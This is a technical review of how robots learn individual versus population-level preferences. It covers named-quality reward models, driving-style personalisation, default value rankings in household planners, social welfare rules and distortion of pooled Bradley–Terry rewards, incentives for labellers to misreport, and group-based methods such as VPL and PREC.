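Some systems score a robot's behaviour separately on qualities that people describe in their own words. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, people watch two runs, name the qualities they want to compare, and say which run is better on each. For a toast-serving task, 295 pairs of runs produced 1,477 comparisons under 41 labels. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as input and scores a run on it, so labels such as "speed" and "fast" don't need separate models.

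The policy then trains on runs and their scores, and at test time a user can request high or low scores on each quality. On four real tasks, with 20 runs per method, it beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points on average. In a simulated task, it also combined qualities in a way the demonstrations had not. They showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg quickly or slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The trained policy placed it on the right peg faster than any demonstration had.

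This again lets users adjust named qualities, but they set target scores rather than weights. A robot can always use weights to choose among the available plans, whereas a user can request scores that no plan achieves. If the only plans are A, B and C, asking for 1 on both speed and quiet doesn't determine which one the robot should use. The researchers acknowledge that choosing suitable target scores is difficult. People can name new qualities between rounds of training, but the finished policy accepts only a fixed set.

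*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights during training but hides them from the user. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The program learned to turn each questionnaire into a list of numbers that matches the same person's driving more closely than anyone else's. A driving VLA uses these numbers to represent the user's long-term style, and conversational instructions such as "I'm late for work" adjust that style for the current trip.

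To teach the VLA what such instructions mean, Wang and colleagues had a language model propose weights on safety, efficiency and comfort for each instruction, along with limits such as the minimum time to a collision. Experts reviewed the proposals, and the team trained the car on the resulting rewards. Aggressive instructions then raised its efficiency score by 18.8% relative to conservative ones, compared with 3.7% for the VLA it was built on. When the team kept the three weights fixed and varied only the limits, the difference shrank to 2.6%. The car's response to instructions therefore depended heavily on training with explicit trade-offs that the passenger never sees.

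The instructed style also affected how well the car drove. The car completed 67% of routes under aggressive instructions and 72% under conservative ones. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction lowered one driver's overall driving score from 95 to 84.

Wang and colleagues also compared their VLA with the weight-conditioned driving policy of Surmann and colleagues, using weights estimated from each person's driving. They grouped the drivers by style and checked how often a simulated drive fell into the right person's group. For two drivers whose data the VLA had trained on, its drives fell into the right group 92% of the time, compared with 42% and 58% for the weight-conditioned policy. For two new drivers, for whom the VLA had only questionnaire answers, the rate was 83%, compared with 25% and 33%. Ten evaluators also rated the VLA's drives as much more similar to the person's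 own.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words rather than weights, because the two systems also differ in their underlying models and training data. The results cover only four people. A match to the right group shows that the car drives like people of that type, not like one individual. Above all, the test measures how closely the car's driving resembles a person's own, and Basu and colleagues found that many people prefer to be driven differently from how they drive. Nobody has yet tested the system on a real car.

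### Default values that nobody chose

When a user states no preference, a pretrained model still has to choose what to do. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) studies these choices in vision-language models acting as household planners. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying, and the robot can clean the floor or comfort her. The dataset contains 8,707 such scenes, each with several reasonable actions that favour different values.

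When asked for the most appropriate action, the ten models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy and protecting sensitive information. The researchers then told each model which value to prioritise. The models picked a correct action in 65% to 80% of cases when that value matched their default choice, but in 13% to 25% when it conflicted.

In these conflicts, the models chose the requested action no more reliably than random choice, which would have scored about 20%. The instructions did change some choices, since a model that always stuck to its default would have scored zero. Misunderstanding the actions explains only part of the low accuracy. Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, its accuracy in conflicts was between 16% and 29%.

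These defaults act like a population-level preference, because every household whose robot runs the same model gets the same ranking of values, as with a shared reward. But developers of a shared reward at least collect people's judgements about the behaviour they want, whereas this ranking is a by-product of general training, and no one asked the households whether privacy should come near the bottom. The ranking is also hard to inspect. An owner could notice a weight of 0.05 on privacy in an explicit reward and raise it, but Han and colleagues had to present thousands of scenes to the models to find out how they ranked privacy. Because several models share the pattern, buying a different robot may not help.

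The exact ranking of values is less certain than the finding that it is hard to override. Language models wrote the scenes, the actions and people's imagined reactions, then derived the value labels from those reactions, and an image model drew the pictures. The researchers checked samples of the text and reviewed the final images, but the scenes may still make safety more pressing, or privacy less so, than real homes would. In many of the scenes, most residents may also want the robot to favour safety.

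The problem may not be permanent. Fine-tuning one two-billion-parameter model on these scenes raised its accuracy in conflicts from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen. The ten models were small, mostly between two and eight billion parameters, so larger ones may follow such instructions better.

### What owners of a home robot can set

Home robots now on sale rely partly on settings outside the model. Owners of 1X's humanoid robot, NEO, can give it a list of chores and a schedule, and 1X's order page describes control by voice or phone app. Owners can also mark areas the robot must never enter and have it blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* reports that NEO remembers things about the home to personalise how it interacts.

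The listed settings cover what the robot does, when and where, but not how fast, quietly or carefully it works. They don't depend on how the model ranks values, so a ban on entering the bedroom protects privacy there even if the planner gives privacy little importance. They are also blunt. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* points out that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it, and that blurring faces doesn't hide letters on a table from the 1X employees who steer the robot remotely through unfamiliar chores. A parent can schedule noisy chores for the daytime, but if they need something fetched at midnight, they still have to ask the robot to be quiet, and it may not comply.

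## What happens to individuals when a robot is aligned to a whole population?

Han and colleagues found that household planners rank some values above others because of their general training, so owners get a ranking that nobody chose. A manufacturer could instead choose a shared trade-off by fitting one reward to many people's preference labels. How well this serves individuals depends on how much they disagree and how the fitting procedure handles their disagreement.

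| | Personalisation | Population-level alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the program estimates | One user's weights | One reward for everybody |
| Whose labels it uses | Mainly that user's | Everyone's, usually without names |
| What counts as an error | Behaviour that this user likes less than another option | Behaviour that scores lower for the population as a whole |
| Who bears a bad compromise | The user whose answers the program misread | Users whose weights are far from the average |

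A robot's behaviour can fail as personalisation but succeed as population-level alignment. For example, if a robot working quickly wakes a light sleeper, personalisation has failed for that person, but population-level alignment may have worked as intended because most users wanted the speed.

### One plan for everyone

Suppose 60% of users are speed users, with weights (0.8, 0.2), and 40% are quiet users, with weights (0.2, 0.8). The plans are the original three, with B at (0.6, 0.6).

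| Plan | Speed users (60%) | Quiet users (40%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| B for everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.60** |
| C for everyone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| A for speed users, C for quiet users | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.80** |

The best shared plan is B, which gives every user a reward of 0.6, while personal plans give every user 0.8. With linear weights, the shared plan with the highest mean reward across users is always the one that scores highest under their average weights, which here are (0.56, 0.44) and match no actual user's.

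Personal plans give everyone 0.8 only if the robot correctly identifies which plan each user wants. A user who gets the wrong plan gets 0.2, compared with 0.6 under B. If the robot picks the right plan with probability p, a user can expect 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is more than 0.6 only when p is above two thirds. Below that, B is the better choice even for a single user.

If B scores only (0.4, 0.4), the choice of shared plan depends on the *social welfare function*, a rule that turns many people's utilities into one score. The *Nash rule* multiplies everyone's utilities together. The table shows the equivalent geometric mean.

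| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | **0.56** | 0.40 | 0.44 | A |
| Nash rule | **0.46** | 0.40 | 0.35 | A |
| Utility of the worst-off | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.20 | B |

The Nash rule usually favours even outcomes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an option worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both options have a mean of 2, but the Nash rule picks the first. In the robot example, the Nash rule still picks A, which leaves the quiet users with 0.2. It does so because they are a minority and B isn't good enough to make up for what the speed users would lose.

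If the robot can alternate between A and C from night to night, both groups average 0.5, so the worst-off rule ranks alternating above B. Under the Nash rule, the robot would choose A two nights in three, giving the speed users 0.6 and the quiet users 0.4. As before, an average over many nights does little for someone who needs quiet on a night when the robot chooses A.

### What pooled labels measure

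A manufacturer that wants the plan with the highest mean usually trains a *pooled reward*, a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's labels with no record of who gave them. This method doesn't reliably find that plan.

Suppose 60% of users prefer A to C by 2 units of reward, and 40% prefer C to A by 8. On average, C is better by 2 units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group almost never does, so about 53% of labels favour A. A reward fitted to the pooled labels therefore rates A 0.11 units above C. The second group's preference is four times as strong, but each label records only which plan a user chose, so nearly all of that extra strength is lost.

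This argument assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. But the Bradley–Terry model also gives large rewards to people who answer consistently, and they may just be more attentive. Anyone who rejects comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences could accept the 53% as a fair vote, but they would then be choosing a voting rule and shouldn't describe the result as the best average outcome.

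Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify which voting rule this is. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model, including who gave the label. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but very costly for those who need the money.

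They prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option is preferred to the others. The result assumes that every pair of options is compared equally often and that the model can give each option any score. The next table applies this result to the three plans, with B back at (0.6, 0.6). The rows differ in how reliably people are assumed to answer.

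| How people answer | A wins | B wins | C wins | Pooled choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, rewards as given | 51% | **52%** | 47% | B |
| Bradley–Terry, rewards ten times larger | **57%** | 55% | 38% | A |
| Always pick the plan they prefer | **60%** | 50% | 40% | A |

B has the highest mean utility in every row, but the pooled reward ranks it first only when people's answers are noisy. With noisy answers, the chance that someone chooses a plan rises almost in proportion to how much better it is for them, so the labels carry some information about how strong their preference is. Reliable answers show only which plan each person prefers, so more reliable labels can make a pooled reward worse.

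The result also depends on which behaviours people see. In the middle row, suppose the program generates two more plans that are nearly identical to C. B does better than A against C, so the extra copies raise B's win rate to 59% and A's to only 58%. The pooled choice switches from A to B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-copies as a known weakness of Borda count, and they present a method that reduces it by reweighting the comparisons. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. In the bottom row, this vote would delete every label on which the quiet users disagree with the speed users.

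Pooled labels can at least show that a reward model is missing information that affected the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of one. They tested it on chatbot data in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with nothing to indicate which was which. The visible features explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves.

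They then ranked answers by the low end of the predicted range. With a standard reward model, the harmful answer to a trick prompt scored higher than the safe one 25% of the time. The cautious ranking reduced this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. For a robot, such a ranking would resemble the worst-off rule. With B at (0.4, 0.4), A's scores range from 0.2 to 0.8 and B's stay at 0.4, so B ranks higher.

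### When everyone agrees but the reward does not

Most robots in earlier sections score behaviours with w·r, which ties the score of one plan to the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this kind of reward in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* and find a further problem.

In the bottom row of the last table, A beats B by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 60 to 40. The model that best fits these labels gives B a reward exactly halfway between those of A and C. But B scores 0.1 more on both objectives than the midpoint of A's and C's scores, which is (0.5, 0.5). The model can ignore this advantage only if the two weights sum to zero, so the fitted weights are 0.27 on speed and −0.27 on quiet. The pooled reward therefore penalises quiet, even though every user values it and some value it highly. A robot using this reward would choose A over a slightly quieter version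 scoring (1, 0.1), although every user would prefer the quieter one.

Requiring non-negative weights would only set the weight on quiet to zero. Adding the quieter version of A to the comparisons would fix this example, because everyone would say they prefer it. Ge and colleagues prove that this isn't always enough. For some sets of options, a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks one option above another that everyone prefers to it, even if everybody ranks every option. The same holds for a wide range of similar losses. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so large disagreements elsewhere can outweigh a small difference on which everyone agrees.

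These rewards can also contradict the majority on a pair of options even when some set of weights would match the majority on every pair. Ge and colleagues design a voting rule that avoids both failures. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a later method that produces fewer of these failures than the linear Bradley–Terry model. Neither method measures how strongly people prefer an option, so a majority with mild preferences can still outvote a minority with strong ones.

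### How much average welfare can pooling lose?

A pooled reward describes a user whose preferences best explain everyone's labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this user "mythical" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They measure how much serving this user lowers mean utility using *distortion*, which is the highest mean utility any policy could achieve divided by the mean utility of the policy the method produces. For the three plans with reliable answers, this ratio is 0.60/0.56, or about 1.07. A method's overall distortion is its highest ratio over all possible populations.

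They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and multiply them by β in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a larger β means more reliable answers. (The middle row of the last table has β = 10.) If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.0 for β = 10, however many people answer.

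The proof uses a population whose labels don't reveal which option is best. With β = 10, suppose about a fifth of users value one plan at 1 and every other plan at 0, while the remaining users value that plan at 0 and every other plan at 0.05. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50:50, even though the first plan's mean utility is about 0.20 and every other plan's is 0.04.

Pooled Bradley–Terry learning can do worse than this limit, but only by a bounded amount. Alipour and Goyal (2026) show in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the distortion of Borda count is at most twice the limit, or 10 for β = 10, compared with the earlier bound of 25 by Gölz and colleagues. *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the limit exactly. Without using a reward, it looks for a policy, or a random mixture of behaviours, that no alternative beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

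That guarantee covers only the mean, not each user's share. In the lower two rows of the Borda table, A beats both B and C head to head, so Nash learning also picks A. The quiet users then get 0.2.

Developers of language models usually also keep the trained policy close to the pretrained one. Under this constraint, Gölz and colleagues found cases where RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the behaviours people compared and those the pretrained model tends to produce. Without the mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate. So disagreement among users doesn't by itself make RLHF fail badly, and a robot maker can avoid the worst cases by asking people to compare behaviours its robots produce.

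*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes utilities of the form w·r and derives limits on distortion that depend on the number of features instead of the number of options. This suits robots particularly well, because a robot may have five objectives but countless possible paths.

All these figures describe worst cases, and real populations may lose much less. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning a policy chosen for that group alone would have given its members 28% more utility. When the program could serve different groups differently, the figure fell to 1.08. The stakes in choosing a coffee are low, but the ratings come from real people.

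### What a second answer adds

The program can recover much of the lost information if each person answers twice and it keeps their two answers together. In the example with preferences of 2 and 8 units, about 13% of people would contradict themselves when asked about A and C a second time. If everyone instead had the same slight preference for A, the pooled labels would look identical, but about half of people would contradict themselves. The program can therefore use the contradiction rate to distinguish a divided population from a nearly indifferent one.

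Halpern and colleagues report more generally that, with one comparison per person, a program can't tell which option an egalitarian rule such as the Nash rule would choose. With two comparisons per person, and under mild conditions, it can recover the whole distribution of preferences and then apply any social welfare function. They add that how long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly that person feels.

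### Choosing the aggregation rule openly

If a shared reward always applies some voting rule, a manufacturer could choose the rule deliberately. But no rule based only on rankings is ideal. Suppose one user cares only about speed, another only about quiet and a third only about thoroughness. Plan D scores (1, 0, 0.5) on these objectives, E scores (0.5, 1, 0) and F scores (0, 0.5, 1). Two of the three users prefer D to E, two prefer E to F, and two prefer F to D, so whichever plan the robot picks, a majority would prefer another.

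Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises the problem. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair using only people's opinions of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that one way around this is to combine numerical utilities instead of rankings. The difficulty is then measuring different people's utilities on a common scale.

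*The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises a classic argument for adding up utilities, due to the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's choices between risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Suppose society's choices do too, treat everyone alike, and are indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then society must be maximising the sum of individual utilities. The argument is strong for people who accept that society should choose like a single rational person. Others reject this premise because it allows a large loss for the quiet users if the speed users gain enough.

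Park and colleagues offer a family of rules that includes both positions. If uᵢ is the utility of person i and N is the number of people, the score is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha u_i}\right)$$

As α approaches zero, this becomes the mean. When α is large and negative, the result approaches the utility of the worst-off person, and when α is large and positive, it approaches that of the best-off. With B at (0.4, 0.4), the rule picks A when α is above about −3.9 and B when it is below. The formula makes the ethical choice explicit as a single number, but that number means little unless the scale of the utilities is known.

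The zero point of each person's utility scale also matters. Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change which plan has the highest mean, but it can change the choice under the Nash and worst-off rules. Bradley–Terry labels give only differences in utility, so they don't determine where zero is. Nash's original bargaining rule, which Park and colleagues also discuss, measures each person's gain from their worst option. Measured this way, A gives the quiet users zero gain, so its product is zero and the Nash rule picks B instead.

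Park and colleagues estimate every person's reward before combining them, so they need to know who gave each label. A manufacturer with that data could often give each user their own plan. Explicit aggregation is more useful when one behaviour has to serve several people, as in a shared home.

### When people have a reason to misreport

Whenever labels work like votes, people may gain by answering dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is a known feature of Borda count. In the example with reliable answers and B at (0.6, 0.6), the robot uses A if everyone labels honestly. If the quiet users pretend to prefer B to C, B's win rate rises from 50% to 70%, above A's 60%. The robot then uses B, and the quiet users get 0.6 instead of 0.2.

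The speed users might respond by pretending to prefer C to B. If both groups lie, A wins again. But if the quiet users were honest, the speed users' lie makes C win, which is the worst result for the speed users. Neither group's labels then reliably show what it wants.

Other rules are also open to manipulation. In an example from Park and colleagues, people divide 100% between two answers by preference. The rule takes the lowest support each answer receives and rescales the two numbers to sum to 100%. Suppose one person favours the first answer by 60 to 40, and everyone else favours the second by 80 to 20. Honest reports produce a result of 33 to 67. If the first person instead claims to favour the first answer by 87 to 13, the result is about 60 to 40, the split they wanted, however many people disagree.

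To prevent this, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the loss their report causes others. Suppose 60 speed users each value A over C by 2 units, 40 quiet users each value C over A by 8, and the rule picks the plan with the larger total. If everyone reports honestly, C wins by 320 to 120. If one speed user claims a difference of 300, A wins by 418 to 320. Without that user, the others would have had C, worth 320 to them, but they now have A, worth 118. The user is therefore charged 202 units for a plan they prefer by only 2, so lying leaves them worse off.

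The scheme protects against misreporting by individuals better than by groups. If two speed users each claim 300, A would still win if either one were removed, so neither pays anything. The scheme also needs someone with the power to charge labellers. Park and colleagues suggest a government tax or adjustments to what companies pay their labellers. A robot's owner is a customer, and is unlikely to accept being charged for stating strong preferences.

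Personalisation removes the incentive to misreport preferences in the simplest case, where a robot learns only from its user, affects only its user and chooses the best plan for the weights it learns. The user has no one else's answers to counteract, so a false answer can only make the robot worse for them. Park and colleagues analyse misreporting only for a single shared output, so their analysis does not cover this case.

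The incentive returns when these conditions fail, for example when members of a household share a robot. It also returns when a company uses personal labels to train a reward for other customers as well, because each label then influences how everyone's robot behaves.

A robot with few answers from a user may move its estimate of their preferences towards the average user's, which can give them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the average weight on speed is 0.5 and the robot moves its estimate halfway there. A user whose true weight is 0.65 wants plan A, but the robot settles on 0.575 and picks plan B, again at (0.6, 0.6). If the user exaggerates their weight to 0.8, the estimate becomes 0.65 and the robot picks A. Any robot that responds less strongly than its user wants gives them a similar reason to exaggerate.

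### What a shared reward does better

The calculations so far include only each plan's value to the people who gave labels. By that measure, well-informed personalisation can't do worse than a shared plan, because it could always give everyone the shared plan. The case for a shared reward depends on imperfect information and on effects that this measure leaves out.

Limited data is the more familiar problem with personalising a reward, since one user provides only a few labels while a shared reward can draw on thousands. A good shared default can also work better than accurately copying the wrong thing, as the passive driving style did in Haselberger and colleagues' simulator.

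Some behaviour is valuable because everyone does it. It matters little whether robots pass people on the left or the right, as long as people know which to expect. Somebody who meets dozens of robots in an office building can't learn how each owner weights the robot's objectives. A robot that circles people, like de Heuvel and colleagues', might please the owner who asked for it but alarm a visitor. A shared reward would make the robot's behaviour more predictable to both.

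A shared policy is also easier to check because it has only one set of weights to test. The humanoid in *PCHC* was much worse at getting up after a fall under some weights than under others, so a test at a single setting could have missed the problem. A manufacturer that chose one trade-off for everybody also can't blame the owner's settings when something goes wrong.

But a single reward is not enough for accountability. Halpern and colleagues observe that pooling fixes the trade-off between competing values but obscures how it was settled. A user who prefers a quiet robot and asks why theirs is so noisy could get a useful answer from a manufacturer that had published its rule for making the trade-off and its reasons. If the manufacturer had just fitted a model to everyone's labels, it might not know that it had chosen a rule.

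A manufacturer could also personalise only some of a robot's behaviour. It could fix the conventions that only work when everyone follows them, much as Mousa and colleagues fixed the reward terms for proper steps, and let each owner decide how much speed to give up for quiet when nobody else is affected.

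## When is it better to learn from similar users than from one user alone?

A robot that has fifty answers from its owner can fit a reward to those answers alone, or it can also use answers from other people. With only fifty answers, chance strongly affects the estimate, and statisticians call the resulting error *variance*. Adding the more plentiful answers from other people reduces variance but can introduce *bias*, the error that comes from learning about the wrong people.

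For the original three plans, the Bradley–Terry model implies that n answers about A and C determine a user's weight on speed to within about 1/√n. If m users each give n answers, and their average weight differs from this user's by d, the typical error of the pooled estimate is about

$$\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{1}{mn}}$$

More answers shrink the second term but not the first. The table applies the formula to a user whose weight on speed is 0.8.

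| Whose answers the program uses | 10 answers each | 50 answers each | 500 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.32 | 0.14 | **0.04** |
| Ten similar users, averaging 0.75 | **0.11** | **0.07** | 0.05 |
| All thirty users, averaging 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With ten answers from each user, even the estimate from all thirty users is more accurate than the personal one. The personal estimate becomes more accurate at about 360 answers, but much sooner for unusual users. For someone whose weight on speed is 0.2, the average of all thirty users is off by 0.36, so an estimate from ten of their own answers is already more accurate.

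These errors matter only if they change the plan. After 50 answers, the personal estimate falls below 0.6 roughly one time in twelve, and the robot then picks B instead of A. The group's estimate almost never falls that low, while the estimate from all thirty users usually leads to B. But the table is for a robot that already knows which users are similar, and in practice the robot has to work this out from the same few answers.

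### Shared features, personal weights

A robot can learn from everyone what to score, and from its own user how much each score counts. Park and colleagues analyse this idea in the half of their work that deals with personalisation. They write user i's reward for a behaviour τ as

$$r_i(\tau) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(\phi(\tau))$$

Here a pretrained network describes the behaviour as d numbers, φ(τ). The function ψ condenses them to a much shorter list of k features that all users share, and θᵢ contains user i's k weights. Training fits ψ and everyone's weights to all the labels at once. For a new user, it keeps ψ fixed and fits only that user's weights.

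Suppose there are 100 users, each description has 1,000 numbers, and ψ is a linear function that produces five features. The program would have to fit 100,000 numbers to learn a separate reward for each user, but only 5,500 if the users shared ψ (5,000 for ψ and five weights for each user).

Park and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward a user loses by getting the learned policy instead of the best one. The part of this limit due to the shared features ψ shrinks as the total number of labels grows, but the part due to the personal weights shrinks only with that user's own labels. They also show that with n labels per user, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than some multiple of √(k/n). Shared features therefore reduce the number of labels a user has to give, but the user still has to give enough to set k weights.

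The proof assumes that users are diverse, meaning that their weight vectors spread across all k dimensions. If everyone had weights (0.5, 0.5) on speed and quiet, their labels would reveal only the average of the two scores, and the program couldn't learn to score speed and quiet separately. So disagreement between users makes shared features easier to learn, though a pooled reward treats it as noise. But if none of the earlier users cared about thoroughness, the features may leave it out, and then no weights can represent a new user who cares about it.

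Hwang and colleagues' search robot is the special case in which an engineer supplies the objectives as features and the program learns only each user's weights. This requires no labels from other users, and the objectives have names. Park and colleagues' method recovers features only up to a rotation, so one feature can mix speed with quietness, and a user who wants a quieter robot might have no single weight to raise.

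*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure for language models. It learns a small set of basis rewards from many users' labels and describes each user by a weight vector over them. For a new user, it fits only the weights. The paper contrasts this with earlier methods, including *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), that combine models trained for separate objectives but assume that the rewards and the user's weights are already known.

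### Inferring a user's preferences with a neural network

Instead of fitting weights for each new user, a program can train a network to infer a user's preferences from a handful of labels. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Their method, VPL, represents each user by a vector z:

1. An encoder network takes several labelled pairs from one user and outputs a probability distribution over z. The distribution is broad when the labels leave much uncertain.
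2. A reward network takes z and the robot's situation and outputs a reward. The program trains both networks together to make the users' labels probable under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty that keeps the distributions of z close to a common starting distribution.
3. A policy that takes z as an input trains on random values of z, much as Hwang and colleagues' policy trains on random weights.
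4. A new user labels a few pairs, the encoder infers their z, and the policy acts on it without retraining.

The reward doesn't have to be linear in z, so the method can represent preferences that no weighted sum of fixed features captures. In training, this flexibility made the learned rewards much larger for some values of z than for others. Poddar and colleagues solved this problem by replacing each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that situation to others. This average resembles the Borda count behind a pooled reward, but it covers only one user's preferences, so a majority can't override them.

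VPL was tested with simulated users on four simulated tasks. In one, a mobile robot put a bowl in one of five places in a home, and each of five users ranked the places differently. Most ranked the desk first, so the pooled model favoured the desk for everyone, while VPL recovered all five rankings. With 100 users, VPL also did better than the pooled model. The distributional model of Siththaranjan and colleagues could detect that users disagreed, but not what any particular user wanted.

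VPL also had higher success rates when a robot arm placed a box in one of two spots and when a simulated agent moved to one of several goals in a maze. In the fourth task, a robot tidied a kitchen for users who sorted objects either by function or by material. Accuracy rose with the number of questions, partly because both types of user agreed about some objects, so questions about those objects couldn't show which type a user was. When the program chose questions by information gain, it needed half as many for the same performance.

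In these tasks, each simulated user wanted one of a few clearly different outcomes, such as the bowl on the desk or on the sofa. Inferring how much speed a user would give up for quiet is probably harder, because that preference varies by degree.

### One reward for each group

Even with shared features, a separate model for every user may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also analyse a version with K groups. It keeps the learned features, fits one weight vector for each group, and places each user in the group whose weights best explain that user's labels. Their upper bound on the users' total loss includes a variance term and a bias term. Adding groups increases the variance term, because there are more weights to fit, and reduces the bias term, which measures how much users' labels differ from those of their group.

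However, this limit doesn't show when learning weights for a group works better than learning them for each user. Its variance term shrinks with the number of labels per user, not with the number of users in the group, so it misses the main benefit of pooling. Park and colleagues say the limit is loose mainly because the proof has to cover every possible assignment of users to groups.

They tested both versions on summaries of Reddit posts, using labels from the five people who labelled the most. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, using either personal weights or two groups predicted people's choices significantly better than using a single reward. But each person supplied 5,373 training labels, about a hundred times as many as a robot's owner might give.

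Kim and colleagues designed their method, PREC, for robots whose users each give only a few dozen labels. Users mark single clips as good or bad. PREC then learns the groups and their rewards together:

1. An encoder network learns to predict how the robot's state will change from its current state and action, using recorded motion from all users' clips. This step uses no preference labels, so users' mistakes can't affect it. The program then freezes the encoder.
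2. The program adds a small reward network for each group, which takes the encoder's output and predicts whether a member would call a clip good.
3. For each user and group, the program multiplies together the probabilities that the group's reward gives to the user's labels. It assigns the user to the group with the highest product, after allowing for how common each group is assumed to be.
4. It retrains each group's reward. Members' labels count fully, and everyone else's count with a weight of 0.05, the *leak coefficient*.
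5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 eight times, then trains one policy for each group from the recorded motion.

Choosing a group takes far fewer labels than learning a reward. If one group's reward gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.7 and another's gives 0.5, ten labels favour the first group by 29 to 1. A user assigned to the wrong group early on can move once the rewards have improved.

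The leak mostly affects small groups. Suppose 30 users give 50 labels each. In a group of three, outsiders' labels make up 31% of the total weight in training, compared with 5% in a group of fifteen. The outsiders' labels keep a small group's reward from fitting a few people's mistakes, but they also pull it towards everyone else's preferences. Kim and colleagues prove that repeating steps 3 and 4 never lowers a measure of how well the groups explain the labels, provided the assumed group sizes stay fixed. The process therefore settles, though not necessarily on the best grouping.

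### How well the groups worked

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots from a standard benchmark: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah". They used scripts to simulate 30 users, each with weights on three objectives. For the hopper and walker, the objectives were saving energy, keeping a stable posture and moving with a regular gait. A script labelled a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5.

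The first test used 50 labels per user to check whether PREC grouped users with similar weights. The silhouette score in the table compares each user's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Number of groups | PREC | Best alternative | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.64** | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3 | **0.61** | 0.53 | −0.08 |
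| 5 | **0.54** | 0.27 | −0.22 |

The best alternatives had access to the three true objectives, but PREC did not. With five groups, the strongest alternative estimated each user's weights separately and then grouped users with similar estimates, so errors in the individual estimates carried over into the groups. PREC avoids this by pooling labels while it forms the groups. With two groups, the methods performed almost equally, and on the walker PREC scored slightly below the best alternative.

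The welfare tests used 50 labels per user for the hopper and walker and 100 for the other two robots. Kim and colleagues scored each user's assigned policy by that user's own weights. With three or five groups, PREC achieved higher welfare on all four robots than a pooled reward, individual rewards or a version of VPL. This held for mean utility, the Nash rule and the average utility of the worst-off 30% of users.

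The comparison with VPL is weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues had to adapt VPL to good-or-bad labels and removed its step for inferring new users' preferences. Their welfare tests also omit the most natural competitor, a method that knows the objectives and fits only each user's weights. Their scripted users have personal weights on three known objectives, as Hwang and colleagues assume for their robot's users. The tests therefore don't show that learning from groups beats personalisation when the right objectives are available.

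The shared encoder accounts for much of PREC's advantage. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network, mean utility on the hopper fell from 0.77 to 0.64, averaged over versions with two, three and five groups. Keeping the encoder but removing the leak lowered it only to 0.75. The leak mattered more on the walker, where removing it reduced the average utility of the worst-off 30% from 0.48 to 0.36. But without the shared encoder, the leak slightly worsened results on the hopper and half-cheetah, so it doesn't reliably help by itself.

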